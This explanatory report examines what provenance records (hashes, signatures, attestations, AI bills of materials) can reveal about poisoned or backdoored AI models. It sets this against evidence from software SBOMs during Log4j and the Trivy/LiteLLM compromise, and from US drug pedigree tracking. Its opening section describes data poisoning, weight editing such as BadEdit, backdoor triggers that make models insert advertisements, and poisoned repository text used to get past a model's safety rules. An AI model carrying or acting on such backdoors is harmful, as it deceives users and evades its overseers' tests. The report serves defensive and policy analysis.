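# What provenance records can and cannot reveal about poisoned or backdoored AI models

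## Poisoned models, backdoors and the records meant to trace them

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is stored as one or more large files of numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. A training program adjusts the weights gradually until the model does well on a body of data. An attacker who changes the data or the weights can therefore change the model's behaviour, and someone who later downloads the model has no source code to check for signs of tampering.

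A provenance record is any document or signed statement about where a model, dataset or file came from and how it was made. Other industries already keep such records. Software companies list the components in their programs, and US law requires drug companies to track prescription medicines from manufacturer to pharmacy. Governments and technology companies now want similar records for AI. It is much less clear which attacks on a model these records would expose, and which would succeed even with every record in order.

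### From raw data to a running product

Developers of a large language model begin by collecting text, much of it copied in bulk from public websites. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, far more than anyone could read and check. During pretraining, the model picks up its general abilities by learning to predict the next token in this text. Developers then fine-tune the resulting base model by adjusting its weights on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as written examples of good answers or people's judgments about which of two answers is better.

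Other developers often fine-tune the model again, average its weights with those of another model, or train a smaller model to imitate it. Before running it, they may convert it to another file format or compress it by storing each weight less precisely (quantization). *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that the compressed version often keeps the original's name, although it is a different file and can give different answers. Someone then uploads the file to a public hub such as Hugging Face, and anyone may download it and build it into a product.

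An invented example will be useful from here on. A developer trains base model B on a web corpus, D1, and a licensed corpus, D2. Fine-tuning B on a dataset D3 gives model F. Somebody compresses F into a file Q, and Q runs inside a product P:

D1 + D2 → B; B + D3 → F → Q → P

Four different organisations could easily be responsible for B, F, Q and P, and the seller of P may never have heard of D1.

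### Altered weights, data poisoning and backdoors

NIST sorts attacks on training by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and adds or changes examples to make the resulting model misbehave. In what NIST calls model poisoning, the attacker controls the weights. A plainer name for this is "altered weights", which covers both a small edit to a genuine model and the replacement of the whole file.

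A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On clean inputs the model behaves normally, which *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, includes in its definition. The trigger can be a nonsense string, a common phrase, a coloured patch in a photograph or even a topic of conversation. TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, built thousands of backdoored models for testing. In some of them, a trigger phrase made a language model answer the user's question correctly and then advertise a fictional product. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), states that the model also invented advertisements that suited the question and were not in its fine-tuning data.

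People tend to list these threats side by side, which is a little misleading. Poisoning data and editing weights are things an attacker does, and a backdoor is one possible effect. Either method can produce it. TrojAI mostly used poisoned data, but Reese and colleagues also describe BadEdit, a method that writes a backdoor directly into the weights with just 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. On two language models, of 1.5 and 6 billion weights, BadEdit's success rate was often close to 100%, with a negligible loss of ordinary performance. (An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the model's architecture, the layout of its computations. Reese and colleagues consider this easier to discover, since a buyer can compare the layout with well-known published designs.)

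Not every attack of either kind leaves a backdoor. Poisoned data can give a model a political slant that affects all its answers, and random noise in the weights makes it worse at everything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy study of sabotaged AI systems, expect evaluators to catch both fairly easily because the damage shows up in ordinary tests. The same tests can miss a backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger. This is a large part of the appeal of provenance records, since a model's history may reveal a problem that testing the finished model misses.

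A model's history also matters because a backdoor is something that somebody planted, and tests on the finished file may never settle whether anyone did. Throughout TrojAI, Reese and colleagues had trouble telling planted backdoors from the mistakes of a badly trained model and from adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to fool a model nobody tampered with. The behaviour can look much the same in all three cases.

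It is uncertain how often attackers plant backdoors outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. The lack of other known cases is only mildly reassuring, because Reese and colleagues judge traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

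Ordinary malware in model files is a separate problem. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. SafeTensors, a safer file format, addresses that danger but does not affect how a model behaves once it is running.

In the example, an attacker could get in at almost any point:

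| Point in the chain | A way in | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| D1, web corpus | Plant pages for the developer to collect, or buy a lapsed web domain that the corpus still points to | Data poisoning |
| D2, licensed corpus | Tamper with the text at the supplier | Data poisoning |
| B, base model | Swap the weights for a version trained elsewhere | Altered weights |
| D3, fine-tuning data | Slip in examples from inside the company | Data poisoning |
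| F, fine-tuned model | Edit the weights after training | Altered weights |
| Q, compressed file | Change the weights during compression, or upload a doctored copy under a similar name | Altered weights |
| P, product | Replace the file on the server that runs it | Altered weights |

Backdoors have no row of their own because one could enter at any row, though the likely attacker would differ. Anyone can plant web pages for D1, but Banerjee and Aarne compare this to "spray and pray", since an outsider cannot control whether the pages survive the developer's filters or influence the model as intended. Poisoning D3 usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first and write examples to get around them. But if a company trains on its users' ratings, outsiders could also poison D3 by coaxing bad answers out of the model and giving each a thumbs-up.

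### Hashes, signatures, attestations and ingredient lists

The simplest record is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight in Q changes its hash. If the maker of Q publishes the hash, a user can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and compare the two to check that the files are the same. NIST recommends the same procedure for datasets that developers download from the web, as "a basic integrity check". The check covers only one file. Q and F have different hashes simply because compression rewrote the file, so verifying Q does not verify anything about F.

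A signature is also cryptographic proof that whoever controlled a given key or identity approved exactly this file, but that person may not be the rightful holder. Sigstore's *Security model*, which covers a widely used signing service, lists a compromised identity first among the limits of what the service guarantees.

Attestations are signed statements about how, where and from what inputs somebody produced a file. SLSA, an industry specification for securing software supply chains, uses them to record who built a piece of software, by what process and from what inputs. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes claims of the same form for models, each ending in the words "as attested by identity A". That qualifier matters more for models than for ordinary software. A sceptic can rerun some software builds and check that the output is identical, bit for bit. Cesarano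 and Monperrus explain that training does not repeat exactly. Two honest runs of the same procedure give different weights, so the record made at the time is the only authoritative account of where the model came from.

The standard ingredient list for software is the software bill of materials, or SBOM, a machine-readable list of components. SLSA compares an SBOM to a food label, and its own rules to the hygiene standards and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. The newest official guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in July with US and foreign partner agencies. It applies to all software, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), one of those partners, notes that AI systems may require additional elements.

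The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had already proposed some elements in May, in its guidance on an "SBOM for AI", a list extended to cover models, datasets and related properties of an AI system. These are added to the general elements, because an AI system is also software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it pulled in 11,508 software packages. An ordinary SBOM for P would list packages like these. An SBOM for AI should also lead the reader to Q and, if the makers upstream have cooperated, to F, B and the three datasets. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, presents the aim as transparency and traceability, and expects the guidance to change as AI develops.

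None of this shows whether the model behaves well. Suppose an attacker plants pages in D1, and the planted text gives B a backdoor that survives into P. The records would all still be accurate. The developer did train B on D1 and D2, as the attestation states, every hash matches, every signature is genuine, and the ingredient list is complete.

The makers of these tools mostly acknowledge this, though not consistently. Google (2023) wrote that a signature "cannot answer every question" users have about a model. But Google (2025) stated that signing and checking a model at every step guarantees that users can trust it, provided that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Read literally, that claim is too strong, because the planted pages in D1 do not compromise any infrastructure. SLSA is more careful and warns that it does not address organisations that produce malicious software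 on purpose.

The nearest thing to a record of good behaviour is what the Coalition for Secure AI calls a property claim, such as a signed statement that a model achieved a certain score on a certain test. Such a claim can protect the score from tampering. But a backdoored model can score well on a test that doesn't include the trigger, and the signed statement of that score would be accurate.

### Deterrence, detection, forward lookup and traceback

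Records can still be useful without settling that question, though how useful depends on their purpose. One purpose is deterrence. SLSA argues that signed build records discourage people with something to lose, such as "employees who face risk of getting fired". Banerjee and Aarne similarly think that the threat of prosecution holds back some insiders, and that governments worry about the diplomatic consequences of getting caught. These arguments rest on incentives and would be hard to test, because nobody can count attacks that were never attempted. They also apply only to people whom a record might identify. An insider might hesitate to edit D3 if the company logs every change under the employee's name, but that log wouldn't identify a stranger who plants web pages for D1.

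Detection means that a check flags a problem before anyone knows of an attack. For example, someone downloads Q, finds that the hash doesn't match, and rejects the file. Claims about detection sometimes also include tracing the attacker. In its 2023 post, Google said that signatures make tampered models "detectable" because the model will either fail verification or lead back to the malicious actor. Only the failed verification is detection in the sense used here. If the attacker signs the tampered file with a valid identity, the signature passes, and that identity becomes useful only after someone has found the problem by other means.

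Once an attack is known, the task is forward lookup, which means finding every product that contains the bad component or descends from it. Companies had to do this quickly in December 2021, after a serious flaw was discovered in Log4j, a very common piece of logging software. Two years later, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate the search for those models, because no software connected the dataset to its descendants.

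Traceback works backward from a misbehaving product to the component or event that caused the problem. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a hypothetical example in which auditors find that a model is biased and follow its lineage, the datasets and earlier models it was built from, back to the compromised data.

Tracing P back to D1 requires only that each maker along the way listed its own inputs. Tracing forward from D1 to P requires someone to gather and search the records of everyone who might have used D1, directly or through another model, and the developer of B may not know who downloaded it. Tracing back is also difficult, because the chain branches: P derives from Q and F, F from B and D3, and B from D1 and D2. A complete lineage therefore gives the investigator a list of possible sources, and if the source is a web corpus like D1, the planted pages may be a handful among billions.

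## Whether software ingredient lists sped up incident response

Software companies have been writing SBOMs for several years, so there is now some evidence on whether the lists make forward lookup faster, though hardly anyone seems to have measured the effect. Supporters tend to assume that they do. MITRE's *Leveraging SBOMs Throughout the Enterprise SDLC* (2026), a guide to using the lists throughout software development, says that SBOMs enable organisations to find vulnerable components rapidly and "accelerate incident response". CISA's July guidance similarly states that organisations that can check their SBOMs for a newly announced flaw respond significantly faster than those without SBOMs, but it gives no figure and cites no study. The claim is plausible, but the best-documented emergency gives it little support.

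### How the lookup should work, and where it can fail

Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling program. The supplier built it from several hundred components, including a free logging library, and sent the hospital an SBOM, which the hospital stored. If someone later finds a flaw in the logging library, the response should go like this:

1. Somebody announces the flaw. The announcement names the component and the affected versions, usually as an entry in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known software flaws. The first announcement may be incomplete, and there is no announcement at all until someone discovers the flaw.
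2. The hospital searches its stored SBOMs for that name and those versions. The search will miss the library if the supplier never sent an SBOM, or if the SBOM and the announcement spell the library's name differently. It will also miss the library if the SBOM covers only the components that the supplier chose directly, and the library came in as part of one of those.
3. The hospital works out which of its machines run the scheduling program. An SBOM describes the program and not where anyone installed it, so the hospital needs a separate inventory of its own systems.
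4. Staff install a fixed version. They may first want to check whether the program uses the faulty part of the library at all, and they may have to wait weeks for the supplier to release a fix.

An SBOM directly speeds up only the search for affected software. If that search used to take three weeks and the rest of the response took another three, even an instant search would only halve the total time.

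### What happened with Log4j

The flaw in Log4j, a free logging library, let an attacker take over many Java programs just by getting them to log a specially written line of text. Analysts at NIST rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

The fullest account of the response is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board, a US panel of government officials and industry security experts, consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals during a 90-day review. It found that nobody had a list of Log4j's users, because the volunteers who maintain the library do not track who uses it or how. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages, and the people running the finished systems often did not know it was there. Researchers also kept finding further flaws. The first fixed version came out on 10 December, and three more followed by the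 end of the month.

CISA set up a public web page listing affected products, and researchers and vendors around the world sent in additions, in effect doing the forward lookup by hand.

SBOMs are meant for emergencies like the Log4j vulnerability. The Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used them, and "none reported having leveraged them to identify vulnerable deployments of Log4j". It attributed this partly to the SBOMs themselves, which were hard to process automatically because different SBOMs described their fields differently and some lacked version numbers.

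Organisations with an SBOM may have been able to find Log4j quickly, but the Board asked what SBOM users had actually done and heard of no case where anyone had found it this way. Some later writers still present Log4j as a demonstration of SBOMs' importance. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025), a study of SBOM files in open-source projects, does so on the grounds that organisations that had one "could quickly analyze their dependency tree".

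The best-known number from the review is the 33,000 hours that one federal cabinet department reported spending on its response, roughly a year's work for 16 people. That figure covers the department's whole response, and the Board does not separate the time spent looking for Log4j from the time spent fixing it. It therefore does not show how much time SBOMs would have saved, although people sometimes read such figures that way. Carnegie Mellon University's *Realities of SBOM* (2023), a slide deck, puts an improvised Log4j response at about 10,000 person-hours and $400,000 to $900,000. The slides offer this estimate to illustrate the possible return on investment, and it does not come from comparing organisations with and without SBOMs.

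December 2021 was a very early test of SBOMs, because the US government had published its first minimum elements for them only that July. The Board doesn't say how many SBOM users its finding is based on, or estimate how many organisations had SBOMs at the time. If few did, and most of those had only just started, it isn't very surprising that nobody got much use out of them. The finding is therefore decent evidence that SBOMs did not help in 2021, but weak evidence about whether they can help at all.

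The review also contains some indirect support for the idea. The Board found that the organisations that responded most effectively already understood where they used Log4j and had mature processes for managing their systems. Israel's national cyber directorate, for example, combined vulnerability scanners with a detailed database of its systems and data from internet providers. Knowing what software you run seems to help, even if the knowledge came from ordinary asset inventories and scanning. But the same organisations also had more technical staff and better-rehearsed emergency plans, and the review cannot show how much of their speed came from the inventory.

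An SBOM could fill a gap in an ordinary asset inventory, which might list the hospital's scheduling program but not the library inside it. The Board pointed out that common scanning methods also often missed Log4j, because developers had embedded it within other components. It therefore recommended that organisations keep accurate inventories and that developers ship SBOMs with their products, though it called SBOMs promising but limited.

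### Who has the lists now

Four years later, many more companies produce SBOMs, but far fewer receive them. ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, drew 334 responses in late 2025. It found that 78% of respondents had started adopting SBOMs, including 44% who were still running pilots or using them in a limited way. Only 9% described their adoption as mature and fully automated.

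The results for purchased software are much worse. Among respondents, 39% said manufacturers never supplied an SBOM with off-the-shelf products, another 39% said they rarely did, and 2% said they always did. Nearly half (45%) reported that at most a quarter of their suppliers met their SBOM requirements.

ENISA also asked respondents about the gap between generating SBOMs and using them. The most common answer, at 44%, was a moderate gap, while 23% reported a significant one and only 7% had closed it. Matching the components in an SBOM to known flaws was quite or extremely challenging for 58% of respondents.

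These figures probably overstate adoption. About two thirds of the respondents worked for organisations with more than 250 employees, and over 80% worked for companies directly affected by the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that will require makers of digital products to keep SBOMs. Small firms that the law doesn't cover have less reason to adopt SBOMs or to answer a survey about them.

If another flaw like Log4j appeared, a typical respondent could probably search the software it had written itself, since about three quarters of respondents had at least partly automated the creation of an SBOM for each release. For software it had bought, it would often have to email suppliers again, as in 2021.

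The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from December 2027, but it may not change this as much as hoped. Manufacturers will have to give market regulators an SBOM on request but will not have to publish it. The SBOM needs to cover only top-level dependencies, the components that the manufacturer included directly. An SBOM for the scheduling program could therefore meet the legal minimum and still leave out a logging library that came inside another component. Buyers can ask for more in their contracts, though only 10% of ENISA's respondents required SBOMs from their suppliers.

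### Whether the lists are accurate

A software ingredient list that leaves out the vulnerable component may be worse than no list, because a hospital will search it, find nothing and move on. CISA wants buyers to be able to conclude from a component's absence that a new flaw in that component does not affect them.

Current tools are probably not good enough to speed up incident response. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six tools that generate software bills of materials (SBOMs) on 3,287 popular code repositories written in C/C++, Java and Python. They ran the tools in October 2024 and newer versions of them a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs in total. In the first round, the tools' package lists agreed only 7.84% to 12.77% on average, depending on the programming language. The problems persisted in the second round, and new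 versions of the same tool often disagreed with the old ones, so a company could get a substantially different list for the same program by switching tools or just updating one.

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement comes from giving the tools the wrong file. Programmers usually write a project file that names the packages their code uses directly, often with a range of acceptable versions. A package manager then installs those packages and whatever they depend on. The better package managers also write a lock file, which records the exact version of everything installed.

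SBOM tools can miss many packages when they work from a project file instead of a lock file. The project file for gym, a widely used Python library for training AI systems by trial and error, listed 15 packages. Two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, found only five of them because they skipped every entry that gave a range of versions. After Zhou and colleagues produced a lock file for gym, both tools found the same 32 packages.

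Zhou and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, starting from 2,414 open-source repositories in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. Wherever they had a usable lock file, Syft and Trivy agreed perfectly with each other and with the lock file, across more than 270,000 entries. This result is encouraging but narrower than "100% accuracy" suggests, because the researchers took their correct answers from the same lock files that they gave to the tools. The test shows that both tools can read a lock file, but not whether the lock file covers everything in the finished product. For instance, if a programmer copies someone else's code straight into a project, the package manager doesn't install that code and so doesn't record it in the lock file.

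Many projects also have no lock file. Zhou and colleagues tried to generate the missing ones automatically and succeeded for 96.4% of the Rust projects but only 19.1% of the Python ones. They blame the variety of build tools that Python programmers use, and think picking the right tool for each project would prevent most of the failures. That seems likely, though someone would still have to pick the tool for each project.

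### False alarms from accurate lists

Zhou and colleagues gave the accurate SBOMs to two vulnerability scanners, programs that compare each listed component with databases of known flaws. They then checked the results by hand for 16 repositories. Only nine of the scanners' 113 alerts were real, so 92.0% were false.

A "false" alert here usually meant that the program contained a component version with a known flaw but never used the flawed part. One Ruby project, for example, contained an old copy of activesupport, a large library. The scanners raised ten alerts about it, nearly all for attacks over the web. The project used only a small part of the library and never loaded the vulnerable modules, so none of the ten attacks would have worked.

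Checking whether the program ever calls the vulnerable function can filter out many of these alerts. This check cut the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine real ones. Zhou and colleagues could automate it for the programming language Go, whose vulnerability database lists the affected functions in a form that software can read, and it cut 121 alerts in 12 projects to 31. Most other databases give this information only in ordinary prose, if at all.

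The 92.0% figure comes from 16 repositories, too few to generalise to all 2,414 or to software in general. It is also more relevant to routine security work than to emergencies. With a flaw as dangerous as Log4j's, many organisations would rather patch every copy than spend a day proving that one of them is harmless. False alarms probably do their damage more gradually, because staff who learn that nine in ten alerts are false may stop reading them and miss a real one.

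CISA's answer is to add a security advisory in which the supplier states whether a flaw affects its product. This could save buyers a lot of checking. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, the advisory only communicates the result of an analysis that the supplier still has to do.

### What the 2026 minimum elements changed

The July 2026 guidance addresses several of these complaints. The 2021 version called only for top-level components. CISA now wants an SBOM to include every component, however deeply nested, and wants the author to state whether any missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. It also wants a hash of each component, the stage at which the SBOM was made (before, during or after the build), and the name and version of the tool that produced it, which is quite useful given how much the tools disagree.

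The author's signature is another new element, but a signed list can still be wrong. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as outside the scope of the guidance. It also states that the minimum elements create no new requirements, so a supplier breaks no rule by ignoring them.

CISA is more optimistic about data quality than the research seems to justify. In explaining its changes, it writes that quality has improved so much since 2021 that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate", but it cites no measurements. Wang and colleagues tested tools from October 2025, nine months before this guidance, and still found fundamental gaps. CISA may have in mind better-run companies that generate their SBOMs from lock files during the build.

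### Looking for measured response times

No published study appears to have made a controlled comparison of how quickly organisations respond to incidents with and without SBOMs. ENISA's survey asked for opinions on the value of SBOMs and did not measure response times. In it, 29% of respondents thought that SBOMs added "quite a lot" to operational efficiency.

Most of the specific numbers come from companies that sell SBOM or security products. Anchore, which makes Syft, promises in its webinar *Rapid Incident Response to Zero-Day Vulnerabilities with SBOMs* (2025) to save hours of manual analysis and find a new flaw "with a single query". Sola, another vendor, claims in *LiteLLM supply chain attack* that its product can check a customer's code for a compromised package in about three minutes, compared with the half a day an investigation might otherwise take.

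These claims are plausible, because computers are good at searching lists. But Sola's three minutes covers only one search, with the lists already in place. It leaves out suppliers who never sent an SBOM, machines nobody recorded and the work of installing the fix. It is therefore not comparable to the department's 33,000 hours, which covers the entire emergency.

A fair test would not be very hard to run. Researchers could choose a harmless component at random and ask teams at several companies to find every copy of it. Half the teams, assigned at random, would use stored SBOMs and the rest would use their normal methods. The researchers would record the time taken and the copies missed. Random assignment would deal with the problem in the Log4j evidence, where organisations with good inventories were also better prepared in other ways.

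### The Trivy and LiteLLM compromise

An attack in March 2026 came close to testing whether software ingredient lists speed up incident response. *CVE-2026-33634* (Cheezum and Raghunarayan, 2026) recounts how, on 19 March, a group called TeamPCP broke into Trivy, the free tool that appears in the SBOM studies above. The attackers added password- and key-stealing malware to Trivy's official releases and to its GitHub Action, a ready-made step that companies use to run Trivy automatically when they build software. Five days later the attack spread to LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call more than 100 language-model providers through a single interface. The attackers had stolen LiteLLM's publishing credentials and used them to release two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

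In principle, this incident was well suited to SBOMs. Companies knew the exact package and versions, and the Software Improvement Group (2026), a consultancy, puts the period of exposure at just over five hours on 24 March. A company that had stored an SBOM for every build could have searched for the two version numbers and learned almost at once whether any build included them. The consultancy writes that the fastest organisations to respond were those that "already knew what was in their pipelines". This fits the Log4j findings, but the consultancy gives no response times or numbers of organisations to support it.

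But the search would have found only a small part of the damage. Security Arsenal's *Trivy Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026), a security company's guide to the incident, reports that over 95% of the roughly 2,500 affected organisations were exposed through Trivy before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. Companies use Trivy while building a product, but it does not normally end up inside the product, so an ordinary SBOM would not list it. Most victims could therefore have searched all their SBOMs for LiteLLM, correctly found nothing, and still have lost their passwords.

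CISA's new field, which names the tool used to generate an SBOM, would help a little. It would show Trivy and its version if a company had used Trivy to write its SBOMs, but not if the company had used Trivy only to scan for flaws. To find Trivy reliably, a company would need a record of its build process as well as its software's ingredients.

An SBOM can also miss a compromised version that was installed only briefly. Suppose a server installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 at noon on 24 March and updated to a clean version that evening. An SBOM made the next day would be accurate but show no problem, so the company would also need one made while 1.82.7 was installed. Legit Security's *When Your Scanner Becomes the Weapon*, another vendor's guide, warns that part of the malware in 1.82.8 stays behind after someone removes the package. It advises companies to search for the leftover files and replace every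 password and key the malware could have reached. An SBOM can identify the affected machines, but most of that work would remain.

### Components that nobody has reported yet

All of these uses begin after someone has announced the problem. A scanner compares the components in an SBOM with the flaws in a database and raises an alert when it finds a match. When the first malicious version of LiteLLM came out on the morning of 24 March, an SBOM could have listed its name, version and hash correctly, but a scan would have raised no alert because no database had a matching entry yet.

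The warnings came from people who had examined the malware. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the public record of the flaw, links to guidance that Microsoft published on 24 March. It also shows that CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 26 March, a week after the attack on Trivy. *Dr. Zulfikar Ramzan on LiteLLM Compromise* (Ramzan, 2026), a comment for the security company Point Wild, calls relying solely on databases of known flaws "fundamentally broken". That is a vendor's phrasing, but the databases could not have protected the first victims.

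An SBOM can also fail to warn of a flaw that nobody planted on purpose. The Log4j developers accepted the faulty code in July 2013, and an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021. For those eight years, a perfect SBOM would have listed Log4j without giving anyone a reason to worry about it. The developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw. The Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 by someone with the right experience could have caught it, but the volunteer developers lacked the resources for one.

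## Whether drug pedigree tracking sped up recalls and investigations

Prescription drugs should be a better test than software of whether records speed up an emergency response. Many software buyers never receive an SBOM, but since 2015 US law has barred pharmacies from accepting most prescription drugs unless the seller provides a record of where they came from. The law also sets deadlines for answering investigators.

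Drug pedigree records usually show who owned a drug. It is much less clear that they have sped up recalls or investigations, because government auditors checked whether the records were complete and consistent but did not measure how long either took.

### What a seller passes to a buyer

Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in November 2013. It applies to manufacturers, repackagers, wholesale distributors and dispensers, which are mainly pharmacies and hospitals. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a company selling a drug to another company originally had to hand over three things by the time of the sale:

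- **Transaction information:** the drug's name, strength, form and code number, the size and number of containers, the lot number, the dates, and the names and addresses of the buyer and seller.
- **Transaction history:** the same information for every earlier sale, back to the manufacturer.
- **Transaction statement:** the seller's declaration that it is authorised to trade and did not knowingly ship a suspect drug or give false information, among other things.

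Together these make up the drug pedigree, which companies must keep for at least six years. It ends at the pharmacy, because the Act does not require a record when a pharmacist dispenses a drug to a patient. A pharmacy has to use its own prescription records to find the patients who took a recalled drug.

At first, companies traced drugs by lot, a batch that the manufacturer identifies by a single number. If a manufacturer discovered that lot 7 of a blood pressure drug was contaminated, it would look up which wholesalers had bought that lot, the wholesalers would look up which pharmacies they had supplied, and the pharmacies would check their shelves. This method had a weakness, because a pharmacy had to record the lot number only if the seller provided it.

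The Act then required companies to trace individual packages. Since November 2017 manufacturers have had to print an identifier on every package, containing the drug's code, a serial number, the lot number and the expiry date. From 27 November 2023 companies were also supposed to exchange these identifiers electronically at every sale. This probably helps most with theft and counterfeiting, where a few bad packages may carry the same lot number as thousands of good ones. Serial numbers are less necessary when a whole lot is recalled.

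A company can have a record for each package without anyone having looked at each one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security at the Package Level* (2024) allows a buyer to scan the barcode on a case and infer what is inside, provided that the seals are intact. If a factory worker packed the wrong bottles, the error could pass from company to company until somebody opened the case.

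### How quickly companies must answer

The deadlines apply when a federal or state official asks for records during a recall or an investigation of a suspect drug. Manufacturers and wholesalers originally had one business day to reply, and never more than 48 hours, but since November 2023 they have had 24 hours. Pharmacies have two business days. The government can set a different deadline for a request if circumstances call for it. A company that concludes it is holding a counterfeit or stolen drug has 24 hours to warn the FDA and any direct trading partners that may have received it.

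The 2023 changes made one part of an investigation harder, however, because they ended the transaction history. Until then, a pharmacy's file was supposed to name every previous owner, so an investigator could get the whole chain with one request. Each company now passes on information only about its own sale, and the Act requires it to have systems that can gather the rest on request. NABP, the US association of state pharmacy boards, calls this one of the most significant effects of the new rules, because inspectors no longer find the history at the pharmacy.

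Gathering the history may take minutes if those systems work well, but otherwise the investigator has to ask one company at a time. For a simple chain of pharmacy, wholesaler and manufacturer, that could take two business days plus another 48 hours, even if everyone meets the deadline. Starting at both ends of the chain would help, since the manufacturer can use the serial number to look up which wholesaler bought the package.

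### Which rules are now in force

FDA has postponed package-level tracing several times. It first announced that it would not enforce the new rules for a year, until November 2024. Shortly before that year ended, it granted further exemptions to companies that had at least begun to set up their electronic connections. FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1)* (2024) explains that companies were struggling with missing or erroneous data, and could not sort it out without significantly delaying deliveries, including of drugs already in shortage. (DSCSA is the Act's abbreviation.)

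| Type of company | End of the exemption |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesale distributors | 27 August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies | 27 November 2025 |
| Small pharmacies | 27 November 2027 |

This August, FDA extended the last date, 27 November 2026, by another year. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines a small pharmacy as one whose owner employs 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. The agency wants time to assess whether such pharmacies can do electronic tracing at all, including whether they can afford the equipment. More than 500 small dispensers answered its survey, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), a notice from NCPA, the trade association for independent pharmacies.

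Package-level tracing therefore now applies to everyone except the smallest pharmacies and, when dealing with them, their suppliers. These pharmacies must still buy only from authorised sellers, keep access to their transaction records and investigate suspect drugs. *A Refill on Relief*, a guide to the extension by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, cites an April 2026 FDA warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics. The company had handled drugs that lacked the required identifier and could not show that it had dealt only with authorised companies.

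The requirement to pass on a drug's transaction history ended on schedule in November 2023, but because of the delays, the systems meant to replace it did not have to be ready until 2025, or 2027 for small pharmacies. For a year and a half or more, a company could lawfully pass on less information than before, even if it could not reassemble the rest electronically. Investigators could still ask each company for its own records, but the records available at the pharmacy had become worse for some purposes.

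### The inspector general's audit of 44 drugs

The best evidence on whether the records work comes from *Ownership—But Not Physical Movement—of Selected Drugs Can Be Traced* (2020), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the US health department. The auditors examined the older, lot-level system by tracing 44 drug products that pharmacies had dispensed to Medicare patients in early 2018.

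The auditors deliberately chose difficult cases. All the products came from a list of ten medicines at high risk of theft or counterfeiting, such as the arthritis drug Humira and the HIV drug Truvada. The pharmacies were independent and had dispensed drug combinations that could cause severe interactions, which the auditors took as a sign that the pharmacies might also be lax in other ways. The results are therefore not an estimate for the whole country.

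For each product, the auditors asked the pharmacy for its records and used them to identify the wholesaler. They then asked the wholesaler for its purchase and sale records, and the manufacturer for its record of the sale. They counted a product as traced only if the drug's name and code, the lot number, the number of containers, and the buyer's and seller's names and addresses all matched at every step.

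By this standard, the auditors could trace the ownership of 37 of the 44 products, or 84%. The other seven failed for fairly mundane reasons:

- For four packages of Humira, the manufacturer's documents left out the wholesaler's street address.
- For two packages of Spiriva, a lung drug, the manufacturer and the wholesaler gave different numbers of containers.
- For one package of Abilify, an antipsychotic, the wholesaler refused to provide any records. It told the auditors that complying with the Act was too time-consuming, and they reported it to FDA.

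A difference in how companies count packages could slow down a recall. In one of the Spiriva cases, the manufacturer recorded selling 64 containers and the wholesaler recorded buying 32. The auditors think the manufacturer counted individual containers while the wholesaler counted cases of two, but an investigator who saw only the two numbers could not be sure. If the wholesaler then showed that it had sold all 32, that might account for the entire shipment, or 32 containers might have been stolen or still be in a warehouse. Someone would have to find the invoices or telephone the wholesaler. Package-level records should prevent this confusion because they list a serial number for each of the 64 containers.

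The audit's main result is that the auditors traced 37 of the 44 products, but an appendix puts the number at 43 without explaining the difference. Most likely, the auditors could identify the owners of 43 products, and the records also matched for 37 of them. The higher figure may be more relevant to a real investigation, since an investigator who knows a wholesaler's name can usually find its street address.

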